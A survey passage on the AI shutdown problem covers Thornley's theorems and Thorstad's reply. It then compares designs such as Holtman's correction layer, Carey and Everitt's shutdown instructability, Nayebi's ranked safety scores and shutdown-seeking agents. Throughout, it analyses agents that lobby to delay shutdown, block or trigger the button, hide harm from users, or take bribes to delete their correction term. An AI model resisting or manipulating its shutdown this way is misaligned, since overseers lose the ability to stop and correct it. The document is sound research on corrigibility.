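Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short run or a long run before shutdown, and can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, so it also prefers it to the short run. For the same reason, it prefers the short run to a long run with 1 fact. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a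 short run with a long run, and at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. If it can influence a button that decides between the two runs in one of those 30 or more pairs, the First Theorem applies.

### What a patient agent will give up

The First Theorem's setting ignores the effort that manipulation takes, and designers might hope that an agent will prefer to spend that effort on its work. The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up.

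It represents a trajectory by the utility the agent gets at each step, and assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity. It also assumes *Pareto Indifference*, meaning that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories with the same utilities at every step and the same shutdown time. The last assumption is patience, meaning that in at least some cases the agent will accept *e* less utility now for a large enough gain later, and will refuse *e* more now if the later loss is large enough.

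Compare a plan that runs its course with the same plan cut short by shutdown before the later step. By Completeness, there are three possibilities:

- If the agent prefers to continue, it likes a third option even better, which is to give up *e* now and gain more later. So it will sacrifice *e* to continue on those terms instead of keeping the *e* and shutting down.
- If it prefers the shutdown, it likes that more than taking an extra *e* now and continuing with less later. So it will pass up *e* to be shut down.
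- If it is indifferent, both results follow.

If designers made an agent exactly indifferent between continuing one particular plan and shutting down, it would still give up something it valued to avoid shutdown in one similar case and to cause shutdown in another.

Thornley assumes that a final step without discoveries makes no difference to the fact-finding agent, so it is indifferent between discovering 50 facts before an empty step and discovering 50 facts before an immediate shutdown. If the agent is fairly patient, it should prefer discovering nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now and nothing at the next step. It therefore also prefers nothing now and 101 facts later to 50 facts and an immediate shutdown. It will give up 50 facts, along with the resources that would have gone into finding them, to delay shutdown by one step, and a more patient agent would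 give up more.

Thornley concludes that designers face two trade-offs between usefulness and accepting shutdown. An agent that distinguishes more finely between outcomes will more often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more to act on that preference. But an agent that is bad at telling outcomes apart, or that ignores the future, isn't much use.

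The Third Theorem gives the amount an agent would give up to manipulate the shutdown button, but not how much manipulation would require in a given case. Designers could train an agent to be impatient and then try to make reaching the button take more effort than the agent would spend. Thornley finds this promising, but it is unclear whether people can keep manipulation that difficult for a very capable agent.

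Another way to avoid the First Theorem's conclusion is to make the agent dislike manipulation for its own sake, which violates the theorem's third premise. Thornley thinks an AI trained this way might learn to avoid only the methods its developers penalized, the same weakness Soares and colleagues saw in penalties. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the AI from taking an unusually good opportunity to manipulate. Designers who write the utility function directly can set the exact strength of the aversion, but they still have to define manipulation.

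The theorems leave designers few options for agents with a written goal, because a maximizer of a fixed utility function over trajectories automatically satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, Option Set Independence and Better Chances. Designers can penalize manipulation, make the agent impatient, or let its utilities change with its options, as Armstrong's correction does. Thornley counts this last approach as a violation of Option Set Independence and thinks it shows some promise, despite the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

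He went through the premises and found none that a useful agent could clearly be trained to violate in a way that would clearly keep it from interfering with its shutdown button. He was working on giving up Completeness, which also means giving up the utility function.

### An agent that someone has asked to stop

In June 2026, Thorstad accepted that the First Theorem is valid but doubted that it supports the conclusion people draw from it, that an AI about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to switch off. He replaced the original problem with a "catastrophic shutdown problem", in which the agent must shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to human extinction or something comparably bad, must not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent that finished its math problems before obeying an order to stop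 might meet these requirements even though it would fail Thornley's test.

The change makes the problem easier and suits Thorstad's purpose of examining arguments for existential risk. It is less suitable for designers who want an off switch for ordinary mistakes, because an agent could cause a disaster without threatening humanity, for example by drugging a town to keep people satisfied.

Thorstad also criticizes a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents whose reward function comes from training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behavior in training. If one of these functions favors shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces another that doesn't, as long as the agent cares enough about the future. When there are many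 such states, most of the functions oppose shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained systems carry lessons over to new cases. For example, someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino one just because it never came up before. He seems right that the theorem can't show much without the assumption, though the assumption isn't needed for an agent whose designers wrote the reward function. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven trained language models, which are not explicitly specified maximizers. The models mostly complied with requests to shut down, but none complied fully in every scenario.

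Thorstad's objection to the First Theorem applies to written goals as well. He disputes only one premise, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, though he notes that some philosophers reject others, such as Transitivity and Backward Induction. His example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to, because its preference changes once someone has given the order. In Thornley's setting, no one asks the agent to stop. Thorstad adds a step in which a person does, and argues that this changes two things.

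The first is what the agent believes. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be catastrophic. An agent that takes this evidence seriously may prefer to be off, and by the First Theorem it will then help get the shutdown button pressed. This doesn't require the agent to violate any of Thornley's premises.

The second change is to the options the agent chooses between. When someone asks the agent to stop, a history in which it blocks the button differs from one in which it complies, because only the first involves defying a person. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between the two, so the disputed premise fails.

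Whether the first change makes a difference depends on the utility function. Suppose the factory machine expects to make 1,000 units if it runs and none if it stops, and it concludes from an urgent request that running has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that halts production. If a catastrophe means zero units, running still has an expected value of 600 units, so the machine resists. Because its goal counts only units, even the worst possible outcome scores the same as stopping, so running has the higher expected score unless catastrophe is certain.

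Now suppose its designers gave a catastrophe a utility of −10,000. At a probability *p* of catastrophe, running is worth 1,000 − 11,000*p*, which falls below zero once *p* passes about 9%, so the machine then prefers to stop. The designers don't have to get the number exactly right, since at −5,000 the machine would still stop at about 17%. This supports Thorstad, because an agent with a rough concern for people might respond to a serious warning even though its goal was wrong in many other ways.

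But the function has to include the concern with the right sign, and the machine has to believe the people who warn it. Carey's faulty system still treated its orders as evidence, but a sign error made it carry on. The second change also needs a term in the function for defying a request, and the designers would have to define defiance broadly enough to include persuading people not to make the request.

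Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of that and still not destroy humanity after an emphatic warning. He concludes that anyone who uses the First Theorem to argue for existential risk must also defend the assumption that the agent will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. He does not discuss the Second or Third Theorem.

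No reply to his paper appears to have been published by early October 2026. Commenters on *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, a LessWrong post of Thornley's results, had already touched on the same point. One granted that if developers succeeded in training agents to follow instructions, people could shut those agents down. How likely developers are to succeed remains open, and none of the three theorems addresses it.

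## Designs since 2019 that claim to accept shutdown

Thornley's theorems leave room for a few kinds of design, and since 2019 several researchers have claimed to have found one that accepts shutdown. Some kept a written utility function and changed how it treats the shutdown button. Others dropped one of the five requirements or gave up ordinary maximization. Where these designs come with proofs, the strongest results show that the agent shuts down after the button is pressed. The results are weaker on whether it leaves the button alone and whether the machines it builds also shut down.

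### A correction measured from the moment of the press

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) presents a safety layer that designers could add to any utility maximizer. Holtman claims the resulting agent satisfies all five requirements from 2015, plus a sixth of his own.

In his test case, an agent runs a simulated car factory for 25 steps. In each step, it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. An electric car always earns the agent 1. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterward. If the agent doesn't try to influence them, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. But the agent can also build nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

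Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press whenever lobbying has any effect. If each round delays the press by two steps, the agent keeps the button unpressed for the whole run.

Holtman's correction is a single payment that the agent receives just after the press:

*f* = V(normal reward from now on) − V(shutdown reward from now on)

Here V is the total reward that an agent pursuing a given goal could expect from the current state. The 2015 correction is undefined when the agent is certain that the button will be pressed. Holtman's agent is often certain of this, but it can still calculate what its factory would earn if the factory kept running from the same state.

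If the factory machine's remaining normal work would be worth 10 and an orderly shutdown is worth 3, the machine again gets 3 + 10 − 3 = 10 after someone presses the shutdown button. In Holtman's simulations, the corrected agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power he tried, and it switched to electric cars after the sixth step.

Measuring from the moment of the press also stops the agent from using the button to make up for bad luck. If a coin has already landed tails, the correction gives the agent only what its normal goal is worth after tails. Holtman simulated a gamble that either doubled one step's production or reduced it to nothing, with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. An agent with a version of the 2015 correction gambled even when its chance of winning was 30%. The arm did not affect the choice of Holtman's agent, which gambled only if its chance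 of winning was at least 50%.

### Why the agent keeps its shutdown goal

The 2015 model treats the utility function as outside the world, where nothing can alter it. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world, so the agent or something else can change it. The agent predicts how a successor with a changed reward function would behave, and scores the result with its current one.

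Suppose the machine could turn itself into a successor that keeps working after a press. Its shutdown reward after a press would then be 0 instead of 3, but the correction would still subtract 3, because that is what an agent with an intact shutdown goal would get. The machine would end up with 0 + 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 3 + 10 − 3 = 10 if it kept its shutdown goal, so it keeps the goal. Holtman proves that the machine has an incentive to do so as long as there is some chance of a press.

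The incentive doesn't extend to the equipment the agent would need for shutting down. If the cranes on a building site have no stop function, even an agent with an intact goal couldn't stop them. The shutdown reward and the amount subtracted then fall by the same amount, so the loss cancels, as it did in 2015. In one simulation, electric car production was going to be disabled at step ten, and the agent could prevent this by building one car fewer at step three. It didn't, and it produced nothing from step ten on.

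Holtman's remedy subtracts 10,000 from the normal reward in any state where an agent pursuing the shutdown goal would score below a threshold. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car. The correction alone had also left it indifferent between two equally expensive ways to run a second assembly line, one that obeyed a stop signal and one that ignored it. With the penalty added, it chose the one that obeyed.

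This penalty would also solve the crane problem, but the designers have to choose the threshold. If they set it at −500 and cranes without a stop function would score −1,000 after a press, the agent will pay to include the function. But if a cheaper but still dangerous design would score −499, the agent has no reason to do better.

Holtman also uses the penalty to get around the conflict between building stoppable subagents and otherwise maximizing U_N. He proves that before a button press, his agent acts exactly like a maximizer of the normal reward with the penalty included. The agent gives up some production, in this case one car, to stay stoppable, and he treats this as a permitted exception to the fifth requirement. That seems sensible, since few people who wanted an off switch would object to so small a loss.

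He also tried giving the agent only 90% of the correction, so that outcomes after a button press would have a small effect on its choices. The agent built the stoppable assembly line, but it also began lobbying for the button press to be delayed.

### What the proof leaves to engineers

Holtman proves that the agent meets two of the requirements exactly. It pursues its normal goal until the shutdown button is pressed, and then it shuts down. The proofs assume that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function untouched. They also assume that the scores don't depend on which version of the goal the agent holds, and that nothing else in the world reacts to which version it holds.

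He has no such proof that the agent will leave the button alone. In a simulation, he let the agent press or disable the button at step three and varied how these actions affected that step's production. If either action cut production by 1%, the agent did neither. If they had no effect, it was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone. If they raised production by 1%, it either pressed or disabled the button.

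Holtman therefore wants engineers to make interference difficult. In his example, people at a remote center keep sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue using its normal goal. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a press of the shutdown button. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. Since the correction has already removed any gain from avoiding shutdown, a modest barrier may be enough. But the barrier has to outweigh every *other* gain the agent could get from interfering, and the designers can't be sure they have thought of them all.

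The gamble with the arm shows how the agent might cause a press. Building the arm took no resources in that simulation, so the agent built it whenever the odds favored gambling. If building it took resources and the agent could gamble without it, the agent would not build it.

Another weak point is subagents that do only part of the job. Suppose the agent builds a petrol engine plant. The shutdown reward counts finished cars, so neither it nor the penalty gives the agent a reason to include a stop function in the plant. Holtman plausibly expects capable agents to want control over their subagents anyway, because their plans may change, but being able to stop the plant doesn't give the agent a reason to do so after the stop button is pressed. Designers could penalize unstoppable subagents directly if they could define "subagent" and "stopped" without loopholes.

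Holtman added in the revised version that he had since found an agent that meets all six requirements but still does some lobbying for other reasons.

### Bribes and an imaginary saboteur

No agent can accept shutdown in every possible world, as Holtman illustrates with an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring. He also imagines a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. In the simulation, the agent refused an offer of four cars but accepted six, then began lobbying to delay the shutdown button press.

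An extra penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the figure to about 5,000 cars. With a very large penalty, however, the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites. It might also give cars to anyone who threatened to alter the function, even if the threat was hardly credible.

Holtman discovered a stranger failure when he couldn't complete his proof without assuming that the world doesn't react to which goal the agent holds. The correction subtracts the reward that an imagined agent with only the shutdown reward function would get. After a button press, the real agent behaves like the imagined one but still has the full reward function in its memory. It can therefore build a device that reads the agent's memory and slows down electric car production only if it finds the bare shutdown reward function there. This never happens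 in reality, only in the calculation of the subtracted term.

If the device lowers the imagined agent's result from 3 to 1, the factory machine gets 3 + 10 − 1 = 12 after a press and 10 if it keeps running. In the simulations, an agent that could build such a device did so and lobbied for an early press.

Subtracting a utility function creates this danger. In the 2015 model, the real result and the subtracted amount always fell together, but Holtman's device separates them. His revised correction gives the imagined agent the same stored function as the real one, so no device can distinguish the two agents. The proof for this version needs only the assumption that the agent can keep its reward function intact.

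### How much the layer proves

In the abstract, Holtman offers the layer for "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", which other alignment researchers challenged in a later online discussion. One critic took this to mean that the method could be applied to any superintelligent maximizer with certainty that it wouldn't resist deactivation. The critic pointed out that nobody knows how to reliably identify an event such as "people pressed the button" inside an advanced agent's model of the world. An agent that receives only a 0 or 1 signal can't tell whether a person or a falling rock pressed the button.

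Holtman replied that any press should stop the agent, whatever caused it, and that an occasional accidental stop is acceptable. By "corrigible" he meant that an agent has the listed formal properties under the stated conditions, and he had never guaranteed zero risk. The critic still thought that indifference to a button was necessary but not sufficient. The critic thought it mattered more that a mind defer to people because it might be wrong in ways it can't fix, but didn't know how to begin formalizing that.

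The objection about world models is somewhat weaker for agents whose designers have written down the goal and the stop signal. A more serious problem is that in Holtman's own simulations, a 1% gain in production was enough to make his agent interfere with the button.

### What indifference secures, and on what conditions

An agent can obey every order and still keep people from giving the right ones. Carey and Everitt therefore assess the agent and the person together. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if three conditions hold:

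- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down if the person asks, even in situations where the person would not in fact have asked.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a worse expected result than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would leave the person, on average, no worse off than some neutral level.

Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions has at least neutral expected value for the person.

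They require obedience even in situations that never arise, because people change their minds. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down when it should. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the same behavior would be worth −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. An obedient agent that keeps a person vigilant still does at least as well as shutdown after such a change, as long as the change doesn't make the person less vigilant.

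Carey and Everitt find that the 2015 form of indifference secures only a weak version of this property, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur. Even that depends on four assumptions:

1. Any first action that maximizes the normal reward, given that no request comes, leaves the person vigilant.
2. After any such action, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, a request and no request both remain possible.
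4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down leaves the person no worse off than the neutral level.

The proof starts from the 2015 result that an indifferent agent chooses its first action as if no shutdown request were coming. The first two assumptions imply that, after this action, the person is vigilant and the agent is able to obey. If the designers set a large enough penalty for continuing after a request, the agent obeys.

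These assumptions include most of what the 2015 researchers could not achieve. The construction agent violates the second, because it can't stop cranes it built without a stop function. The first fails whenever deception helps with the ordinary task. Suppose a chatbot is rewarded for long conversations, and some users would switch it off if they knew it was harming them. Indifference means it has no reason to hide the harm to avoid shutdown, but it will still hide the harm if doing so also makes conversations longer, and the users won't know to ask for shutdown.

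Olah and Taylor's causal rule does better in this analysis. It makes the agent give weight to a world where the shutdown request comes regardless of what the agent does, so the agent has a reason to stay stoppable and to avoid building unstoppable subagents. Carey and Everitt prove that the rule secures the full property if some obedient policy exists and the agent's best policy is cautious and keeps the person vigilant. Vigilance is again an assumption, since the rule gives the agent no reason to inform people properly.

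Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximizes the task reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as fixed constraints. It is correct by definition if any policy satisfies them. But vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge is a difficulty. Designers who could write that function down could tell the agent to maximize it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of people or penalizing actions that are hard to reverse. Carey and Everitt expect some of these to fall short, because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability one.

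Their definition also permits some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person wouldn't have to switch it off because the overall result is good. The second and third of the 2015 requirements are stricter in this respect because they concern the agent's incentives regarding the button, not the overall result.

### Ranking safety above the task

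Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper from January 2026, claims the first complete formal solution. The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which the assistant can also send messages and neither side sees everything. The assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. Its utility function adds up five scores:

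- **Deference:** +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
- **Switch access:** a penalty for any change in the probability that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
- **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
- **Caution:** a penalty for changing a set of other measures, compared with doing nothing. One measure might be whether the assistant's values are still the same.
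- **Task:** the ordinary task utility, which lies between −*B* and *B*.

Each score has a weight, from α₁ for deference down to α₅ for the task. The weights must decrease in that order and leave large enough gaps:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₄ > (2*B*/|*c*|) × α₅

Here |*c*| is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how small a side effect can be and still outweigh the task. If *B* is 1 and |*c*| is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. Waiting instead of acting at once is then worth 68 points, and telling a lie loses 44. The best task result is worth only 2 points more than the worst. Even a side effect of 0.1 loses 2.1 points, so no task result can make up for it.

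Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch as it was, tells the truth and avoids side effects. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, the assistant defers even when it is sure what the person wants, because deference has the largest weight.

Soares and colleagues had asked how much ordinary utility an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behavior. Nayebi answers that it should give up any amount, which could make the assistant useless. If every worthwhile plan changes one of the measured quantities by 0.1, the assistant will propose a worthless plan that changes none of them. How often this happens depends on the measures, which Nayebi leaves to the designers. People also have to approve every action.

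The switch-access score penalizes increases in access as well as decreases, so an assistant that found its off switch broken would lose points by repairing it. A silent assistant tells no lies, so it appears to earn the full truthfulness score even if it knows of a danger. Nayebi has to assume Carey and Everitt's vigilance to show that people benefit overall, but the truthfulness score gives the assistant no reason to provide the information that vigilance may require.

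Nayebi also proves that no single ordinary reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment where the agent can tamper with its reward to get more than twice the best normal amount and some catastrophes score higher than being off. The ranked design is a weighted sum, so it is still a single utility function, but it avoids this result by including terms for deference, honesty and side effects. Designers have therefore gone back to penalties, with weights large enough that the task can never outweigh them.

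Penalties still cover only what designers manage to define, but Nayebi argues that one score can reflect a harm that another misses. For instance, a true statement that misleads people into doing something irreversible would lower the caution score. This works if at least one of the chosen scores reflects the harm.

### Many rounds and many machines

The guarantee becomes much weaker when the assistant acts over many rounds. Nayebi's theorem for this case allows for small errors in the scores and in the assistant's planning. It assumes that each safety margin is larger than

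2*M*γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is how much the assistant values the next round compared with the present one, and *M* is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅.

This restricts γ severely. The margin for caution is |*c*|α₄ − 2*B*α₅, which is less than α₄. *M* is more than 4α₄, because the three weights above α₄ are all larger than it. So γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, which means γ must be less than 1/9. With the weights in the example above, γ must be less than 1/2,000. The theorem therefore covers only assistants that barely care about the next round, and by Thornley's argument, agents that impatient aren't much use.

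A low γ also weakens the guarantee. The limit on the probability of a violation contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. If γ is 1/10, this factor is about 1.1 billion after ten rounds, so the limit is informative only if the errors are tiny. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that a more patient assistant won't misbehave, though this doesn't show that it would.

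Nayebi defines the action that creates a subagent so that the subagent gets the same five scores, and every descendant therefore obeys shutdown commands if the original does. The construction agent of 2015 instead had to choose whether to spend a little effort making its cranes stoppable. Nayebi's caution score might penalize unstoppable cranes if one of its measures covered them, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

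The paper also considers an agent whose values an attacker has overwritten. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety rules. Such a program could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is the halting problem that Alan Turing showed to be undecidable. Checking only a limited number of steps is feasible.

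### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking proposal drops the requirement that the agent not cause its shutdown button to be pressed. Their agent's only final goal is to be shut down, so it will press the button once it is capable enough to reach it. They regard this as a tripwire that could reveal dangerous capabilities. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) also makes shutdown the agent's goal.

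The main objection, as with large shutdown rewards, is that the agent may do harm to get people to press the button. The tripwire partly answers this, since an agent that can easily switch itself off doesn't need to threaten anyone. But designers who want the agent to work can't leave the button within its reach. They have to make shutdown depend on finishing a task, which gives the agent a motive to find a quicker way to get people to switch it off. The proposal is safest when the agent can switch itself off more easily than it can manipulate people, but that is also when the agent will do the least work.

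### Agents that don't compare short runs with long ones

Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness and so allows preferential gaps. His agents have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would have no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, and would still have none if the long run had five.

The agent also needs a rule for plans with uncertain lengths, because without one it might still give something up to change the odds of shutdown. Thornley wants it to compare plans separately at each length and ignore how probable each length is. Suppose leaving the button alone gives the factory machine 3 units if someone stops it early and 10 if nobody does. Blocking the button uses up half a unit, which leaves 2.5 or 9.5. Blocking is worse at both lengths, so the machine doesn't do it, however much blocking would lower the chance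 of a press.

Audere called this condition weak indifference and proved that an agent that meets it and has no circular preferences must turn down some favorable bets about its own shutdown. It is less clear whether the agent could gain by arranging which outcomes coincide with shutdown, as the agent with fixed weights did when it tied its button to the asteroid.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested a way to train such agents. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to delay shutdown. Within a series of runs, the reward for coins shrank each time an agent repeated a run length.

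If each repetition multiplied the reward by 0.9, for example, an agent that always delayed shutdown would get 90% of the normal reward on its second run and 81% on its third. It would earn more by varying the length of its runs and collecting as many coins as it could in each. The trained agents learned to choose between lengths roughly at random and to collect coins effectively. This is encouraging, but random choice in a grid world is weak evidence about whether a capable agent would give up resources to influence its operators.

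### Duties instead of indifference

*Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts no matter how much value they would produce. Designers could forbid an agent to interfere with its shutdown button and let it choose freely among its other actions. They would then not have to balance the value of running against the value of stopping.

Designers would still have to define interference, as they would for a penalty or a list of forbidden actions, and decide how much risk of it the duty allows. If the duty forbids any action with the slightest chance of interfering, the agent may be unable to act. If it allows a 1% chance, the agent has a reason to look for high-utility plans that stay just below that limit.

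### The designs compared

| Design | Shuts down when pressed | Doesn't prevent the press | Doesn't cause the press | Subagents also obey | Otherwise pursues its task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman's layer | Proved if the goal stays intact | Depends on making interference expensive | Depends on the same measures; fails if an arm is free | Incentive proved for successors; assumed for subagents with part of the job | Proved, with a penalty added to the task |
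| 2015 indifference, as analyzed by Carey and Everitt | Only for requests that occur, on four assumptions | Not met: can block presses that follow good luck | Not met: can cause presses after bad luck | Not met: assumes the agent can still obey | Met, as if no request were coming |
| Nayebi's ranked scores | Proved for one round; weak limits for more | Proved for one round, as the scores define it | Proved for one round, as the scores define it | Built into the definition | Weakened: the task ranks last |
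| Shutdown-seeking agents | Met | Met | Dropped | Untested | Weakened: works only to be shut down |
| Thornley's agents | Needs a separate stop mechanism | Intended; tested only indirectly | Intended; tested only indirectly | Untested | Met in small grid worlds, within each run length |
| Agents with duties | Depends on the duty | Depends on how designers define interference | Depends on how designers define interference | Only if the duty covers it | Weakened: only permitted actions |
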